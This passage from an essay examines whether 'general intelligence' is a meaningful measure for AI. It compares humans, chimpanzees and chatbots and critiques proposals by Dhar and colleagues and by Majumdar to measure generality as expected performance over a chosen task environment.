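Schneider counts chatbots as general intelligences, along with dogs and octopuses, because they combine information from different senses or subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. But chatbots lack "strict AGI", which would require them to behave just like a normal person on mental tasks. She doubts developers will ever build such a system, since they would have to weaken the abilities in which AI already surpasses people. If she is right, AI could overtake people in every area without ever having a human-like set of abilities.

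The term "strange intelligence" avoids two problems with "savant." A human savant usually has one outstanding skill, whereas a chatbot has many. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that many autistic people object to the label "savant" because others have used it to stereotype them.

If intelligence has many dimensions, an odd failure doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such mistakes to show that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. They also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see.

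The same reasoning counts against large claims for AI. A high IQ score doesn't prove that an AI system has general intelligence, because the correlations that make such a score a sign of wider ability were found in people.

Both conclusions seem right about a single result, but some results matter more than others. A program that mislabels one altered photograph might do everything else well, while one that can't retain anything new will have trouble with many tasks. The hundreds of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are also better evidence than one embarrassing mistake, because failures are more informative when there are many of them.

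Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they doubt that general intelligence is real even in people. They rely partly on Gardner's theory of separate intelligences, which fits poorly with the *g* factor. Their doubts are more reasonable for comparisons between species, or between people and machines.

### People and chimpanzees

Some comparisons of generality are meaningful even without a complete ranking. People have learned to farm, prove theorems, perform surgery and send probes to other planets, although evolution gave them no instinct for any of these. Chimpanzees, among our closest relatives, have learned none of them. This difference needs an explanation, whether or not anyone can measure generality precisely.

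*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument using other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Neither could survive the other's dive. People have built machines that fly faster than the falcon and go deeper than the whale.

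One objection is that much of the difference between people and chimpanzees might come from what people inherit from earlier generations, such as books, tools and teachers. No single person could build a submarine from nothing. But chimpanzees learn far less than people even when people teach them. In 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, because chimpanzees can't easily produce speech. Washoe learned about 130 signs in just over four years, while a typical four-year-old child knows well over a thousand words.

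Language favours people, but chimpanzees do very well at some other tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was better than university students at remembering the positions of numerals shown on a screen for about a fifth of a second. Ayumu had practised much more than the students, though, and people in a later study did about as well as he did once they had practised. Even if chimpanzees do have an advantage at a few tasks like this, they would come out as the broader learners only on a list made up mainly of tasks chosen to suit them.

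*If Anyone Builds It* admits that there is no mature theory of generality and no agreed way to measure it. That alone is no reason to deny that generality exists, since people could tell hot water from cold long before anyone had a theory of heat. The comparison is imperfect because generality, unlike temperature, may not be a single quantity.

The supplement also suggests how generality could be more than a long list of separate skills. Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can reach places she has never visited and find a way round heavy traffic. Learning the map helps Beth with many tasks. If people often learn in this way and chimpanzees seldom do, that would help explain why people are better at so many unrelated things.

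The supplement concludes from this that generality should be judged by how much something learns, not how much it knows. This rule works well for comparing species, but less well for comparing individuals. After his operation, H.M. learned far fewer new facts than a small child does, but he could do a much wider range of things.

### Replacing "intelligence" with "generality"

Perhaps researchers could avoid these disputes by measuring generality instead of intelligence, as Dhar and colleagues propose. They argue that evaluators need only the first of three assumptions behind most tests of AI: that a system should do many things well (*generality*), that some fixed set of tasks shows how intelligent it is (*stability*), and that intelligence is a real property inside the system (*realism*).

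Their basic definition is an average. A model's generality is its expected score on a task drawn from a "task environment", which is a collection of tasks together with how likely each one is to come up. Suppose Model A scores 0.9 on programming and 0.3 on questions about pictures, while Model B scores 0.6 on both:

| Task environment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% programming, 20% pictures | 0.78 | 0.60 |
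| 50% programming, 50% pictures | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% programming, 80% pictures | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Model A is more general in the first environment and less general in the last, though neither model has changed. The proposal therefore still depends on how evaluators choose and count tasks. Dhar and colleagues say that evaluators need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but they don't say what the sample should represent.

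They also argue that arranging tasks by difficulty keeps the results stable when the mix of tasks changes. But the success rate at each level of difficulty is an average over the task environment. If half the tasks at some level are programming and half are pictures, changing that mix will change Model A's success rate at that level, and therefore the shape of the curve.

Their thought experiment has the same weakness. Three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares only for handball and badminton, so that robot fails at polo. The engineer who aims for generality builds a robot that succeeds at all three, but this engineer included polo from the start. If the next game were ice hockey, which nobody had planned for, both robots might fail.

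Dhar and colleagues give a good reason for using many tasks. They extend a standard result in learning theory to show that testing on *n* tasks makes the guaranteed limit on error about √n times tighter, so 100 tasks give a limit about ten times as tight as one task. However, the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment, and it doesn't help anyone decide which environment to use.

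Majumdar argues that no definition can avoid this choice. He says that calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general. Suppose the pass mark is 95% of tasks and a system succeeds on 95.5%. If 1% of the tasks are replaced by new ones that it always fails, its success rate drops to about 94.5%, which is below the pass mark. This is a good reason not to attach much importance to a pass mark, but the system's abilities have not changed, and its score has barely fallen.

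Dropping the word "intelligence" would not have prevented the argument between LeCun and Hassabis either, which was about the word "general". The proposal is still useful because it requires evaluators to state which tasks they chose, which they can leave out when they make a claim about intelligence. Evaluators could go further and report results for several environments. For example, a third model that scored 0.9 on programming and 0.7 on pictures would beat Model B in every row of the table.
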